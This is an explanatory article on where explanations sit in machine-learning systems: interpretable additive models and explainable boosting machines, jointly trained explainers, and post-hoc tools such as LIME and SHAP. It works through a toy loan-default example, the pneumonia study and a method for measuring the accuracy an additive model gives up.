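# Where to place the explanation in a machine-learning system: interpretable models, jointly trained explainers and post-hoc explainers

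## The three places an explanation can sit

Explainable machine learning studies methods for showing people why a model made a particular prediction. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets by fitting the formula to past cases. Some of these formulas are short enough to read, but many of the most accurate ones have millions or billions of weights. Researchers call these large models black boxes. They also use the term for models that outsiders know only through their inputs and outputs.

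Models that score well on accuracy and fairness still need explanations, because such metrics catch only the problems that somebody has already thought of. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that accepted only candidates with programming experience for a job entering patient data into a computer. Fairness metrics track attributes such as gender and race, so they would not have flagged a preference for programmers.

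Anyone who needs explanations can choose a model that people can read, train an explainer together with the predictor, or attach an explainer to a finished model.

### A toy lender

Suppose a lender needs to predict which applicants will default, or fail to repay. The lender's data are records of past borrowers and how each loan ended. A training algorithm fits a model to those records. The trained model has fixed weights and returns a prediction for each new applicant's record.

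Suppose the records hold only two yes/no features. D is 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 for an applicant who has missed payments. The four combinations are equally common. The lender's black box computes this score:

−2 + D + M + 2DM

The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and each added point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Modellers like the scale because it has no upper or lower limit, so they can add up any number of contributions and still convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

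| High debt (D) | Missed payments (M) | Log-odds of default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The interaction term 2DM adds two points only when both problems are present. High debt therefore raises the score by one point for an applicant with a clean payment record and by three points for an applicant who has missed payments. Debt has no single effect on the score, and any explanation has to deal with that somehow. The formula is visible here, unlike in a real black box, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

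### Before, during or after training

An interpretable-by-design model brings the explanation in before training, when the lender decides what kinds of formula the algorithm may produce. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes this as a constraint on the search: the algorithm considers only models that people can interpret. A common example is the additive model, whose score is a sum of separate functions, each of one input or of a named pair of inputs. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, write it as

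F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where f₀ is a starting score, each fᵢ turns one input into a contribution, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair. With a pair function for debt and missed payments, an additive model can reproduce the toy black box exactly, and a loan officer can read off the parts of the sum. Without one, the model has to give high debt the same contribution for everybody. (Explainable boosting machines, or EBMs, are additive models that learn these functions from small decision trees.)

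A jointly trained explainer is trained together with the predictor, so training it to give reasons also affects how the predictor learns to choose labels. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to label whether one sentence follows from another and to write a reason for the label. Given "A woman is walking her dog in the park" and "A person is in the park", the right label is that the second follows from the first, and a good reason is that a woman is a person and that walking in a park implies being in it.

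A post-hoc explainer is applied after training. For example, the lender could run LIME or SHAP on a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Both methods produce an attribution, a number for each input that represents its share in the prediction. LIME fits a simple model around the one applicant, while SHAP averages an input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Neither method changes the trees. As a result, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes, "the explanation is an output of the explanation method, not of the model".

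Many surveys recognise only by-design and post-hoc methods. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, divides methods into transparent models, post-hoc methods and models that learn several tasks at once. Madsen and colleagues also see a place between by-design and post-hoc methods for models that developers optimise with explanations in mind. This middle position deserves separate treatment because it changes the predictor, which a post-hoc method never does, but can leave most of the predictor unreadable.

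### Two questions that sort the methods

Is the explanation the computation itself? Did producing it change the predictor's weights?

If the explanation is the model's computation itself, the model is interpretable by design. If the explanation is separate from that computation, the explainer is jointly trained when learning to produce explanations changed the model's weights, and post-hoc when the weights did not change.

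Gao and colleagues offer a practical check, causal necessity, on whether an explanation is the computation. The readable parts must lie on the path from input to output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. If the lender changes the contribution of high debt in an additive model from 1 to 0, the prediction changes for every applicant with high debt. Editing a number in a SHAP report leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

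Some methods can be either interpretable by design or post-hoc, depending on how they are used. For example, a lender may distil a black box, which means training a small decision tree to imitate its outputs. If the tree then replaces the black box, it is interpretable by design and should be judged by how well it predicts defaults. If the lender keeps using the black box for decisions and uses the tree only to explain them, the tree is a post-hoc explainer (a surrogate) and should be judged by how closely it matches the black box.

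*Methods Overview* lists further cases where the distinction is unclear. Boosted trees normally count as a black box, but if each tree is limited to a single split on one feature, the ensemble becomes something like an additive model, which is interpretable by design. For a linear model, multiplying each feature value by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives exactly the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. The post-hoc technique can recover the model's computation here because that computation was already readable.

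In neural networks, the explanation often only partly reflects the computation behind a prediction. Attention weights are part of that computation, since they set how much each intermediate representation counts in the network's next step. Madsen and colleagues object to the common reading of these weights as the importance of each word, because in the classic designs an unreadable network has already mixed the words together before attention applies, so the weights need not refer to the words at all. Other models pass their predictions through named human concepts but add a side channel for whatever the concepts miss. Gao and colleagues class these as intrinsic designs that give up some fidelity for better performance, which seems fair as long as somebody measures how much of the prediction goes through the side channel.

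Large language models that write reasons for their own answers are harder to place. If developers trained the model on human-written explanations, that training changed its weights, so the explainer is jointly trained. A separate language model that explains someone else's classifier is post-hoc. In both cases, the written reason is not the computation that produced the output.

### DARPA's three strategies and its chart

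This division became common largely through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In August 2016, the agency's David Gunning presented a programme on explainable AI at a meeting for prospective bidders. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), set out three strategies. "Interpretable models" meant techniques for learning more structured or causal models. "Deep explanation" meant modifying deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, so that the networks learn explainable features. "Model induction" meant inferring an explainable model from any black box. The programme began in 2017 with eleven teams developing explainable systems and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation.

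Interpretable models correspond to the by-design position and model induction to the post-hoc one. Deep explanation is harder to place because DARPA sorted methods by technique, whereas the two questions above sort them by what happens to the predictor. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, counts as deep explanation both networks with built-in explanation facilities and a separate network trained to caption another network's decisions. If the network being explained stays fixed, the captioning network is a post-hoc explainer.

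The slides also included a chart that became better known than the strategies. It plots prediction accuracy against explainability for the main families of models, to illustrate what Gunning and Aha call an "inherent tension" between the two. They describe deep learning as often the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the most explainable and least accurate. DARPA labelled the chart "notional". Its points don't come from a dataset, and nobody measured explainability to place them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) nonetheless cites Gunning and Aha's article, along with one other survey, as evidence that black boxes often outperform interpretable models. That may be true of some kinds of data, but researchers still dispute it, and a notional chart is not enough to settle the dispute.

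DARPA's view had softened by the time the programme ended in 2021. Its managers reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested this was because training a system to produce explanations gives it additional supervision, which can push it towards better internal representations. They acknowledged that this might not hold in every case. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, Gunning's successor as programme manager, gives figures for Guided Zoom, a technique that compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier acquired in training and can then correct the decision. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

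Those gains are useful, but they are weak evidence against the chart. Guided Zoom uses explanation algorithms to double-check a network, which doesn't make the network itself more readable. The results Camburu collects are more relevant because they concern training. On sentiment analysis, adding a module that selects which words the predictor may use did not hurt performance. On commonsense questions, a model that also learned from human explanations beat one trained only on the answers. Camburu accepts that building in explanations can also reduce performance, and in that case recommends considering the plain network with a post-hoc explainer.

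In newer work on language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs built named concepts into training. They found a small performance penalty that stayed constant as they increased computing power a thousandfold. Their largest model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. The controlled scaling runs are a better guide to the effect of interpretability than this 10% gap, which also reflects the other models' use of 2 to 16 times as much computation.

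### Faithfulness and plausibility

Gunning and Aha held that explanations must be judged by how effectively they help human users, so DARPA's evaluations measured satisfaction, understanding, trust and task performance. These are reasonable goals, but meeting them does not establish that an explanation accurately describes the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Suppose the toy lender turns down an applicant with high debt and missed payments, and the letter gives high debt as the reason. The applicant will probably believe it. But high debt alone gives a 27% probability of default, while high debt and missed payments together give 88%. The letter is plausible but largely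 unfaithful, and an applicant who acts on it won't learn from it that the payment record mattered.

An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though those words had nothing to do with the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, as a third property.

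The most troubling combination is high plausibility with low faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. Language models are prone to this failure. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours explanations that sound right to people, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether those explanations are faithful.

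Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. This warning matters more for attention-based networks than for a four-line sum, which readers can check by doing the addition. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses something, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for the cases and purpose it is meant for.

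### What each position costs

The accuracy loss from requiring an explanation is the gap in predictive performance between the model that meets this requirement and the best model available for the same data without it. For yes/no outcomes, researchers often measure performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

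Suppose the toy lender has 400 applicants, 100 in each group, who default at the rates the black box predicts. About 154 default and 246 repay, which makes 37,884 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The black box gives the defaulter a higher score in 25,344 of these pairs and gives both people the same score in 9,996. Counting each tie as half yields an AUC of about 0.80. No model could achieve a higher AUC with these two features, because people with identical records sometimes differ in whether they default.

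The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Removing the interaction from the toy formula makes the scores −2, −1, −1 and 0. Their order stays the same, so the AUC does too, but the predicted probability for applicants with both problems falls from 88% to 50%. That difference would matter to a lender who sets interest rates from those probabilities.

A post-hoc explainer doesn't reduce accuracy, because it leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can lack fidelity. For a surrogate, fidelity is the share of the black box's decisions that it reproduces. Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can miss how the black box reaches its decisions. Suppose the lender rejects anyone whose probability of default exceeds 50%. The surrogate −3 + 2D + 2M gives scores of −3, −1, −1 and 1, so it rejects exactly the same applicants as the black box. Its fidelity is 100%, even though it omits the interaction.

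A post-hoc explainer can also use a lot of computing time, because it may have to query the model many times for each prediction. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* describes SHAP as slow and LIME as unstable. Explanations introduced before or during training tend to need labels. Camburu collected about 570,000 human-written explanations to train and test networks on a single task. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs had to build an automatic system that annotated more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a library of over 33,000 concepts before they could give a language model named concepts.

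Madsen and colleagues (2024) observe that firms assessing loans and insurance risks mostly use post-hoc explanations because they usually lack the staff to develop a custom interpretable model. These firms have to choose between a basic readable model, such as a decision tree, and a stronger off-the-shelf black box.

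## Building an additive model for tabular data

Lenders and insurers usually keep their data in tables, with one row per case and one column per feature. Besides a basic decision tree or a black box, they can fit an additive model to these tables and let the data determine the shape of each curve.

Statisticians write a generalized additive model as

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes/no outcome is the probability of a yes. The link function g converts that probability to a scale on which contributions add up. For the toy lender, that scale is log-odds. The intercept b is the starting score, and each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values. In logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, every shape function is a straight line.

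The first generalized additive models, in the 1980s, used smooth curves called splines (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*). Newer versions build each curve from small decision trees or give each feature its own small neural network. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) uses networks and builds in other properties insurers want, such as curves that are smooth or that only rise or only fall.

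This formula has no terms for pairs of features. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), Lou, Caruana and colleagues noted that standard additive models were significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. They proposed adding a term fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) for each of a few selected pairs. People can view each pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution.

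### The toy lender's additive model

The toy black box gives applicants a score of −2 + D + M + 2DM. Suppose the lender wants to approximate it with one term for high debt and one for missed payments. The sum with the smallest average squared error over the four equally common groups is

−2.5 + 2D + 2M

The coefficient of D is 2, the average of high debt's effect with a clean payment record (one point) and its effect with missed payments (three points).

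| High debt (D) | Missed payments (M) | Black-box score | Additive score | Black-box probability | Additive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2.5 | 12% | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 88% | 82% |

The additive score is off by 0.5 in every group. The black box's scores have a variance of 2.25 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, so the additive model explains 89% of the variance. It also ranks the applicants in the same order as the black box, so the AUC stays at 0.80. But it overstates the risk of applicants with exactly one problem by 11 percentage points.

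A pair term removes the error in all four groups by adding 0.5 to the sum when D and M are equal and subtracting 0.5 when they differ.

In practice, the lender would fit the model to repayment outcomes, not to another model's scores. This usually means maximising the likelihood of the outcomes, which gives slightly different numbers. On the toy data, the fitted model without a pair term would be about −2.9 + 2.2D + 2.2M.

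### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine as part of an open-source Python package from Microsoft. Training starts by sorting each feature's values into bins, with a default maximum of 1,024 bins per feature (InterpretML, *Hyperparameters*). The bins do not change during training (*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, 2025), so a shape function is a table with one number per bin.

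The algorithm then learns those numbers by boosting. It begins with a constant prediction and calculates the residuals, the part of each outcome the model doesn't yet explain. It then uses a single feature to fit a tiny tree, with just one split by default, to the residuals. The algorithm multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate (0.015 by default for yes/no outcomes), adds the result to that feature's curve, recalculates the residuals and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features many times and stops when predictions on held-out rows no longer improve. Since each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a feature add up to one curve.

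In the toy lender example, the outcomes to predict are the black box's four scores, and the learning rate is 0.1. The starting prediction is the average score, −0.5. The residuals average +1 for applicants with high debt and −1 for the rest, so the first tree moves the debt curve to +0.1 and −0.1. The tree for missed payments moves its curve by the same amounts. On the next round, the average residual for high debt is 0.9, so the debt curve moves by another 0.09. After n rounds, the curve's value for high debt is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after 10 rounds and more than 0.99 after 50. Both curves approach plus or minus 1, so the predictions approach −0.5 ± 1 ± 1, which equals the black box's formula, −2.5 + 2D + 2M.

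The low learning rate matters most when features are correlated. Suppose high debt and missed payments always occurred together, so that the only scores were −2 and 2. With a learning rate of 1, the model would assign the whole four-point difference to the first feature in the rotation and none to the second. With a rate of 0.1, it would assign 2.1 points to debt and 1.9 to missed payments. Nori and colleagues use a very low rate so that the order of the features does not matter.

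Since February 2024, the software has by default mixed greedy steps into the rotation, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page. These steps favour the features that currently improve the predictions most. They can raise accuracy but may also change the curves, so anyone comparing an older model with a retrained one should check which software version produced each.

The package trains the model 14 times, each time on a random subsample that leaves out 15% of the rows, and averages the resulting curves. The error bars on each graph show the spread between the 14 versions. InterpretML's *What the FAQ* calls the error bars rough estimates and recommends more scepticism where they are wide, often at values with few rows. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) gives the uncertainty estimates a stronger statistical basis by modifying the algorithm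 to pick features at random and average the trees instead of adding them up.

The last step is to add pair terms. In a tutorial, Caruana (2020) describes freezing the single-feature curves, computing the residuals they leave, and using a fast heuristic called FAST to rank every possible pair by how well it matches those residuals. The user decides how many pairs to keep, and the same boosting procedure fits them. In the toy data, the residuals are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and the only available pair fits them exactly. For yes/no outcomes, InterpretML now adds three pairs per feature by default, so a model with ten features gets 30 of the 45 possible pairs. The InterpretML guidance is to start with more pairs than the user wants and drop the weaker ones.

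To make a prediction, the model looks up one number per term and adds them to an intercept. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* page demonstrates this with a model that predicts a numerical outcome from two features, a country and a number. The intercept is 450. Fiji contributes 84.55 and the value 8 contributes 15.45, for a total of 550. The graphs plot these same table entries, so they show the model itself. For a yes/no outcome, the software converts the total from log-odds to a probability.

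### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

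The reason came from a less accurate system that learned explicit rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that learned this pattern could recommend sending asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

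The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining without that feature, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment that made them look low-risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number, so they went ahead with logistic regression.

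Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with an additive model built from boosted trees. The dataset describes 14,199 patients, each with 46 features, and 10.86% of them died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had one term for each feature and one for each of 10 feature pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the pattern was visible in its asthma graph. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Because training shifts every term to have an average contribution of zero, deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

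The other graphs showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data contained no recorded rates in that range. Apparently the hospitals had entered normal rates as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

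The study's second, larger task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs for both tasks. A random forest averages many decision trees trained on random samples of the data, and LogitBoost is a form of boosting.

| Model | Pneumonia | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
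| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions had the highest AUC on the pneumonia data, but the differences are small. The test set contained roughly 470 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.01. The results are good evidence that the additive model was at most slightly worse than the tree ensembles, but weak evidence that it was better. The table also omits the neural network, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset in the earlier study, compared with 0.014 for the additive model here.

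Much of that lead seems to come from the flexible curves. The logistic regression used age bands and other intervals that medical experts had defined. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same intervals, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The decision whether to correct the asthma curve has to rest on medical knowledge rather than AUC. The asthmatics in the test set, like those in the training set, received intensive care, so a model that rates them as high-risk will probably look less accurate on those records, even though it is safer for deciding whom to admit.

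Editing one curve may also leave part of the pattern in place. If asthma appears in a pair term, someone has to edit that term too. Related features such as wheezing may carry some of the effect, and retraining without asthma could shift more of it onto them. A similar problem can arise when a user forces a curve to only rise or only fall during training, because the algorithm may compensate through a correlated feature. InterpretML's documentation therefore recommends adjusting the curve after training.

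### When a tree, a scorecard or a formula is better

A sparse decision tree applies a few yes/no tests and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Ordinary tree algorithms choose each split for its immediate benefit, so they can miss two features that are useful only in combination. Optimal-tree algorithms search for the whole tree that minimizes prediction error plus a penalty for each leaf. This takes much more computation but can produce a smaller tree with the same accuracy.

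Trees handle interactions naturally. If the toy lender rejects anyone with a default probability above 50%, a tree only has to check whether the applicant has high debt and, if so, whether the applicant has missed payments. Trees work well when the cases fall into a few distinct groups and staff need a rule to follow, but they are a poor choice for gradual trends because they need many splits to approximate a slope. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models on a collection of regression datasets. A plain decision tree had an average rank of 4.78, against 2.26 for an explainable boosting machine. The boosting machine had help choosing its feature pairs, and the tree was not an optimal one, so the gap is only weak evidence of how the best available tree would perform.

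A point scorecard gives a whole number of points for each yes/no condition, and the user looks up the total in a table of risks. It is an additive model on yes/no features, so a model builder must first divide continuous features such as age into ranges. The *EBM feature binarizer* project takes those ranges from the steps in an explainable boosting machine's curves. Scorecards suit people who need to work out a score by hand, such as nurses at a bedside. The toy lender could give one point for high debt and one for missed payments, with totals of 0, 1 and 2 corresponding to default risks of 12%, 27% and 88%. The lookup table captures the interaction only because either problem alone carries the same risk. If debt mattered more than missed payments, a total of 1 would mix applicants with different risks.

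Symbolic regression searches for a short formula built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. On the toy lender's scores, it could recover −2 + D + M + 2DM directly. The method works best when a compact law connects a few measured quantities, as often happens in physics and engineering. Credit data usually involve many weak influences and a lot of noise, so very different formulas may fit about equally well. Readers can then mistake a short formula for a discovery of how default works.

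### Help from tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without further training. Its input combines the new table's labelled rows with the row to be predicted. These models are accurate but opaque, and in 2026 researchers found ways to use them in more readable systems.

Jia and colleagues use a post-hoc explainer to choose the interactions for an explainable boosting machine. Their method, TabDistill, first applies a foundation model called TabPFN to the data. The explainer then hides different sets of features to find which combinations affect each prediction, and TabDistill keeps the combinations that come up most often. The boosting machine learns the corresponding terms in the usual way. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* page shows how to supply a list of interactions to the software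 and describes terms for three features at once as typically unnecessary.

The foundation model is not used in the final predictions. If the post-hoc explainer makes a mistake, the additive model may have poorly chosen terms, but its graphs will still show how it computes its scores.

Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, comparing nine methods for selecting one to eight interactions. Its average rank was 3.05 on classification and 3.52 on regression, against 3.81 and 4.64 for FAST. However, ranks don't measure how much accuracy improved, and the advantage shrank as the models included more interactions. The datasets also had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features each. Nine features form only 36 pairs, and InterpretML's default for classification would include 27 of them. TabDistill is therefore most useful to someone who wants only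 a few pair terms.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, keep the foundation model but change its last step. Their system, KernelICL, makes every prediction a weighted average of the labels in the training data:

prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ

Each yᵢ is the outcome of a past case, either 1 or 0, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. For a hypothetical applicant with high debt and missed payments, the system might give equal weight to the 100 past borrowers with the same record. Since 88 of them defaulted, the prediction would be 88%. A loan officer could look up those borrowers.

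On 55 datasets, KernelICL averaged 82.87% accuracy with weights that fall off smoothly as cases become less similar, nearly matching the 82.91% of a corresponding network with an ordinary final layer. But the weighted average often involved too many cases to inspect. The weights were spread as widely as if the system had used about 29% of the training rows equally, or about 2,900 rows out of 10,000. Using only the five nearest cases reduced accuracy to 81.28%.

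The bigger limitation is that a network people can't interpret still determines which cases count as similar. The weights show exactly which past borrowers influenced a prediction, but not why the network matched them with this applicant. Miftachov and colleagues examined the matches in a diabetes dataset and found that KernelICL's neighbours were especially alike in glucose and body mass index, both established risk factors. That is reassuring for diabetes, but a lender would need to run the same check on its own data. An additive model is easier to use if the lender must report how much each feature contributed.

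### Curves that are not unique

Readers of an additive model can see exactly how it computes a score, but different sets of curves may produce the same scores. In a simple example from Zhang and colleagues, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Centring each curve on zero rules out such shifts.

A pair term can also absorb part of a single feature's effect. In −2 + D + M + 2DM, going from low to high debt raises the debt term by one point. In the centred version, −0.5 ± 1 ± 1 ± 0.5, the same change raises it by two points, although both versions give identical predictions. Before comparing the debt curves of two models, the lender should make sure that each pair term averages zero along both of its features. The lender should also read each debt curve together with every pair term that includes debt.

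Correlated features make individual contributions ambiguous even after centring. In InterpretML's example with three rows of data, Fiji appears only alongside the value 8. Together they add 100 to the intercept, but the data do not determine how much of that comes from Fiji. The split of 84.55 and 15.45 comes from the training algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with artificial data in which three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, directly determine the outcome, and X₅ is almost entirely a function of another feature, X₃. A model with the correct three features had an average error of 0.528, and one that used X₃ in place of X₅ had an error of 0.539. The gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so an analyst could not tell from accuracy alone whether X₃ or X₅ directly affects the outcome.

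The contributions of correlated features can also cancel out. In a synthetic experiment in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025), two nearly identical features received curves that were almost mirror images. Each feature looked important on its own, although together they contributed little. The lender should therefore add up the contributions of closely related features for each applicant and judge those features as a group.

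A useful test is to refit the model with another feature order or a different algorithm and compare the curves. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) points out that if two independent procedures disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged. With strongly correlated features, however, both may have converged on valid answers, and the data cannot determine which is right. The software's error bars cannot replace this test, because they come from running the same algorithm on different subsamples, and that algorithm may divide the credit between two features in much the same way every time.

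Some researchers add a training penalty for correlated curves. Zhang and colleagues object that if two features are identical, the penalty makes the choice between them arbitrary. They would rather show experts several models that predict about equally well. The better approach depends on the purpose. A lender that only needs consistent decisions can use one stable model, while an analyst who wants to learn why borrowers default needs to see the alternatives.

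### Long models and obscure features

An explainable boosting machine keeps at least one term for every feature. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) notes that 300 features produce at least 300 terms, and that InterpretML's default for classification would add 900 pairwise terms. The hospital readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. Each term's graph is readable, but a model this large has too many for anyone to read them all.

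Caruana and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the terms separately for each patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays. For another, the top six terms were all drugs, several used in chemotherapy, which together added about 1.5 points. These lists explain individual predictions well but are not much use for finding errors like the asthma curve, which may rank low for most patients.

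If people need to review the whole model, it should have fewer terms. The lender can remove the weakest terms in rounds, measure the AUC on held-out data after each round, and stop when the drop becomes unacceptable. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for studying genetic sequences, uses ten features and no pairwise terms, so ten graphs show the complete model. It also has a sensible routine for reading a graph, which is to find where the curve changes and then check how many cases support the change.

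People can't understand even a short model if they don't know what its features mean. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". Most applicants know what income is, but few could say how a bank measures character. The paper presents two short questionnaires, one for numerical features and one for categorical features, developed with 1,440 participants. People rate whether they understand what a feature means, how it is measured and why it might be relevant.

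Before training, the lender could give the questionnaire to a sample of applicants and loan officers, then favour the features they understand. The scores measure only what people believe they understand, so it would help to also ask some of them to explain the features in their own words. Even a familiar name can mislead. In the heart-rate data, for example, a value of 0 did not mean that the patient's heart had stopped.

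### Curves mistaken for causes

A curve shows how the model's score changes with a feature, but not what would happen if someone changed that feature in the real world. Caruana and colleagues warn that their models are based on correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change some of the other curves.

A lender could easily run into a problem like the asthma one. Suppose loan officers have always given smaller loans to applicants with high debt. Those borrowers might default less often because their loans were easier to repay, and a model without loan size as a feature would predict lower risk for applicants with high debt. If the lender then used the model to approve larger loans for these applicants, defaults would rise. Caruana (2017) argues that such faults come from the data and the training signal, and that experts have to examine the model to find them.

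The lender should ask how past decisions might have affected the outcomes behind each important curve, and should check curves that contradict experience especially carefully. Plausible curves also need checking, because a feature missing from the data may explain how steep a curve is even when it slopes in the expected direction. So the lender should not tell applicants that paying down debt will reduce their risk by the amount on the graph. Supporting that claim would require an experiment or a study designed to estimate causal effects.

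## Measuring the accuracy an additive model gives up

An additive model's graphs let a lender find and correct errors, but the model may predict less accurately than a black box. Researchers disagree about how large this difference usually is. The lender can measure it on its own data by training both kinds of model on the same records and comparing their mistakes.

### How to run the comparison

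The lender first sets aside test records and trains neither model on them. How it should choose these records depends on how it will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people who work with the same transaction data. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random sample makes a fair test. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. With a random sample, his models could learn from transactions that happened after the ones they are tested on, and would look better than they are. A lender that scores new applicants should also split its records by time, as Bob does.

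Both models should get the same tuning budget. Tuning means trying different settings, such as the learning rate or the number of pair terms, and keeping those that predict best. For *TabArena*, a public benchmark of models for tables, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried the default settings and 200 random combinations for most models. To compare the combinations, they split the training records into eight parts, trained on seven and scored the eighth, repeating this until they had scored every part. They did not use the test records to choose settings. Unequal tuning can reverse a result. In this benchmark, a tuned explainable boosting machine ranked above an untuned LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, but well below a tuned one.

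The lender should compare the additive model with the most accurate black box available, because almost any additive model seems to give up no accuracy when compared with a weak one. In late 2026 the most accurate black box is usually a tabular foundation model, but the lender should also try tuned boosted trees, which are still more accurate on some datasets. It should choose between them using the training records. If it picks whichever does best on the test records, part of the measured gap will be due to luck.

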